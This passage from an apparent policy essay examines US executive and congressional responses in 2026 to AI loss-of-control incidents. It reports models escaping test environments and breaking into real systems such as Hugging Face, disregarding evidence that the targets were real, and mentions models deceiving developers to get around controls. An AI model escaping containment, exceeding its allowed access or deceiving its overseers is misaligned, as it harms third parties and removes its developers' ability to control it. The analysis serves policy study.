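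| California's law, 2025 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | Probably not |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Incidents that need not have caused harm | Possibly |
| International AI Safety Report | Systems outside human control with no clear way to regain it | No |

Stix and colleagues worry that too broad a definition of loss of control will produce so many false alarms that officials stop listening, and that too narrow a definition may cause them to miss the early signs. They suggest three degrees: a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control that does great damage but can be stopped, and a "strict" one that is permanent, such as human extinction. A break-in that ends when the test ends would be a deviation.

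California's law also has a reporting requirement that does not depend on injuries. A developer may have to report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely and did not come from a test designed to provoke it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the House draft required no actual harm but left out this kind of deception. Each text would therefore cover some warnings that the other would not.

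As late as June 23, 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) described existing governance as badly suited to loss of control. Risk-based regulation assumes that people can foresee the harm, ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance, and learning from experience fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible. The paper proposed that philanthropists fund an international body to watch for signs of loss of control, such as unexpected network connections. It noted that nobody had tested its methods on a real loss of control, because nobody had confirmed one.

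### The incidents of 2026

About four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to the newsletter *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its models may also have targeted government websites, Nextgov reported.

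Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blamed the error but also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

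OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains such models without a live internet connection.

The break-ins resemble the Dugway anthrax shipments more than a virus leak. At Dugway, laboratory staff handled live bacteria as if they were dead. The AI testers let models attack real systems that they believed were imitations. In both cases the dangerous work had a defensive purpose. Companies test whether models can hack partly because criminals might use them to do so, and those tests led to the break-ins. After 2001, preparation for biological attacks likewise increased the number of laboratories where an accident could happen.

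These incidents are close to the best test of the competing explanations for why governments neglect accidents. No foreign rival was involved, the public knew which companies were responsible, and the administration relied on those companies to stay ahead of China. A mild response would be consistent with officials avoiding costs and blame, but because nobody is known to have died, officials who simply weighed the harm could also reasonably respond mildly.

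A real test would compare the response to the accidents of 2026 with the response to an attack of similar size. The only rough candidate is from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but Congress passed no law binding AI developers. The accidents provoked a larger reaction than this attack did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the priority claim were true. This is only one comparison, though, and the accidents were more numerous, involved several companies and came when models were more capable.

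### The executive branch's response

Much of the federal response carried no new legal force.

| 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June | Executive order on testing before release | Asks companies to cooperate |
| From the summer | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Existing consumer protection law |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Body within the executive branch |

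The June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated it as a sharp turn for an administration that had been hostile to AI regulation. The summer's break-ins could not have caused that turn, because the order came before them.

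OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord at the White House on September 29. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) concluded that Washington had made self-regulation its official answer to the run of safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke on the day of the signing of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

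The accord closely matches the expectation of self-regulation. Like the American biosafety manual, it describes good practice that no statute requires anyone to follow, though it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility".

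The comparison with biology is incomplete, however. Laboratories had binding security rules and mostly advisory safety rules, but domestic AI policy had no such split, because the June order only asked for cooperation, even on misuse. A similar contrast appears when foreign policy is included, since the limits on chip exports to China are binding and the rules for American developers are not.

In early October, just after ordering federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its other members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House saw AI as a national security issue. Yet by December the force had told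 leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, a measure aimed at the companies' own failures rather than at spies. No federal statute on advanced AI backs that deadline, so it depends on the companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

The Federal Trade Commission has real legal power, but over the narrower question of whether business practices are unfair or deceptive. It could punish a company that misled customers about how well it controlled its models, but a company that openly admitted poor control might be safer from a charge of deception. CBS News reported in October that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.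 The subpoenas do not mean that the commission has found a violation.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress responded with many proposals but passed no law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy planned a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill with Blumenthal. None had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leadership to schedule a vote on their bill, in what Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) called a rare moment of agreement between the parties.

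Three more ambitious proposals were under consideration by December 4. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Status | Approach to unintended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Bill | Independent organizations evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards |
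| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Bill | Independent organizations evaluate models; developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models inside companies; developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with misaligned AI. If it had been in force in July, a company could have sought compensation after a model entered its systems without first showing that someone intended the model to do so. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. CAISI, which was told in 2025 to concentrate on weapons and hacking, would then have some of the strongest powers anywhere to address loss of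 control.

The MONITOR Act centers on approval before release, which might not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, since the models did their damage during tests. The SAFE AI Act comes closer because its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, but those tests can also be dangerous. The most direct remedy would be a containment standard for the tests, comparable to the rules for a high-containment laboratory. California's law has no such standard either, and developers decide for themselves how to isolate a model.

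Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. The act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the other two proposals have none. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one. Any bill that has not passed will expire with this Congress in January, so its supporters will probably have to start again in the next one.

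### What the timing can show

In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason for binding federal standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which don't specialize in AI. People who benefit from laboratory safety rules have never had a coalition like that, so the politics of AI accidents may be less one-sided than those of laboratory accidents.

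OpenAI also lobbied for legislation, emailing congressional offices on September 9 to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Soares had expected profits to make AI harder to regulate than virology. A company that asks for a law may still want a weak one, or one that burdens its competitors more. But public requests like this make it harder for legislators to argue that regulation would ruin the industry.

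The timing of the July bills is weaker evidence that the break-in at Hugging Face prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, days after the break-in. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act the same day. That bill would have required audits and transparency reports. It turned part of the June discussion draft into legislation, so the break-in may have hurried its sponsors but cannot have given them the idea.

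Members were also introducing so many AI bills that some were bound to follow an incident closely. If important AI safety bills appeared at random, at a hypothetical average of one every two weeks, the chance of at least one in the week after any given event would be about 40 percent.

Changes in the content of the proposals are better evidence. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. A draft that makes developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to outsiders also fits the Hugging Face incident. But the change on state laws could be due to the November election, which gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Whistleblowers also came forward during those months, and the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings long before the company's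 models began hacking outside systems. These revelations were partly about the incidents, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the incidents themselves.

There is also still time for a binding federal response. Congress took about nine months after the anthrax letters to extend the select agent rules to possession, and Britain took about as long to change the regulator after Pirbright. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face. If the next Congress passes a law in the spring, the incidents could have caused it, but so could a change of majority.
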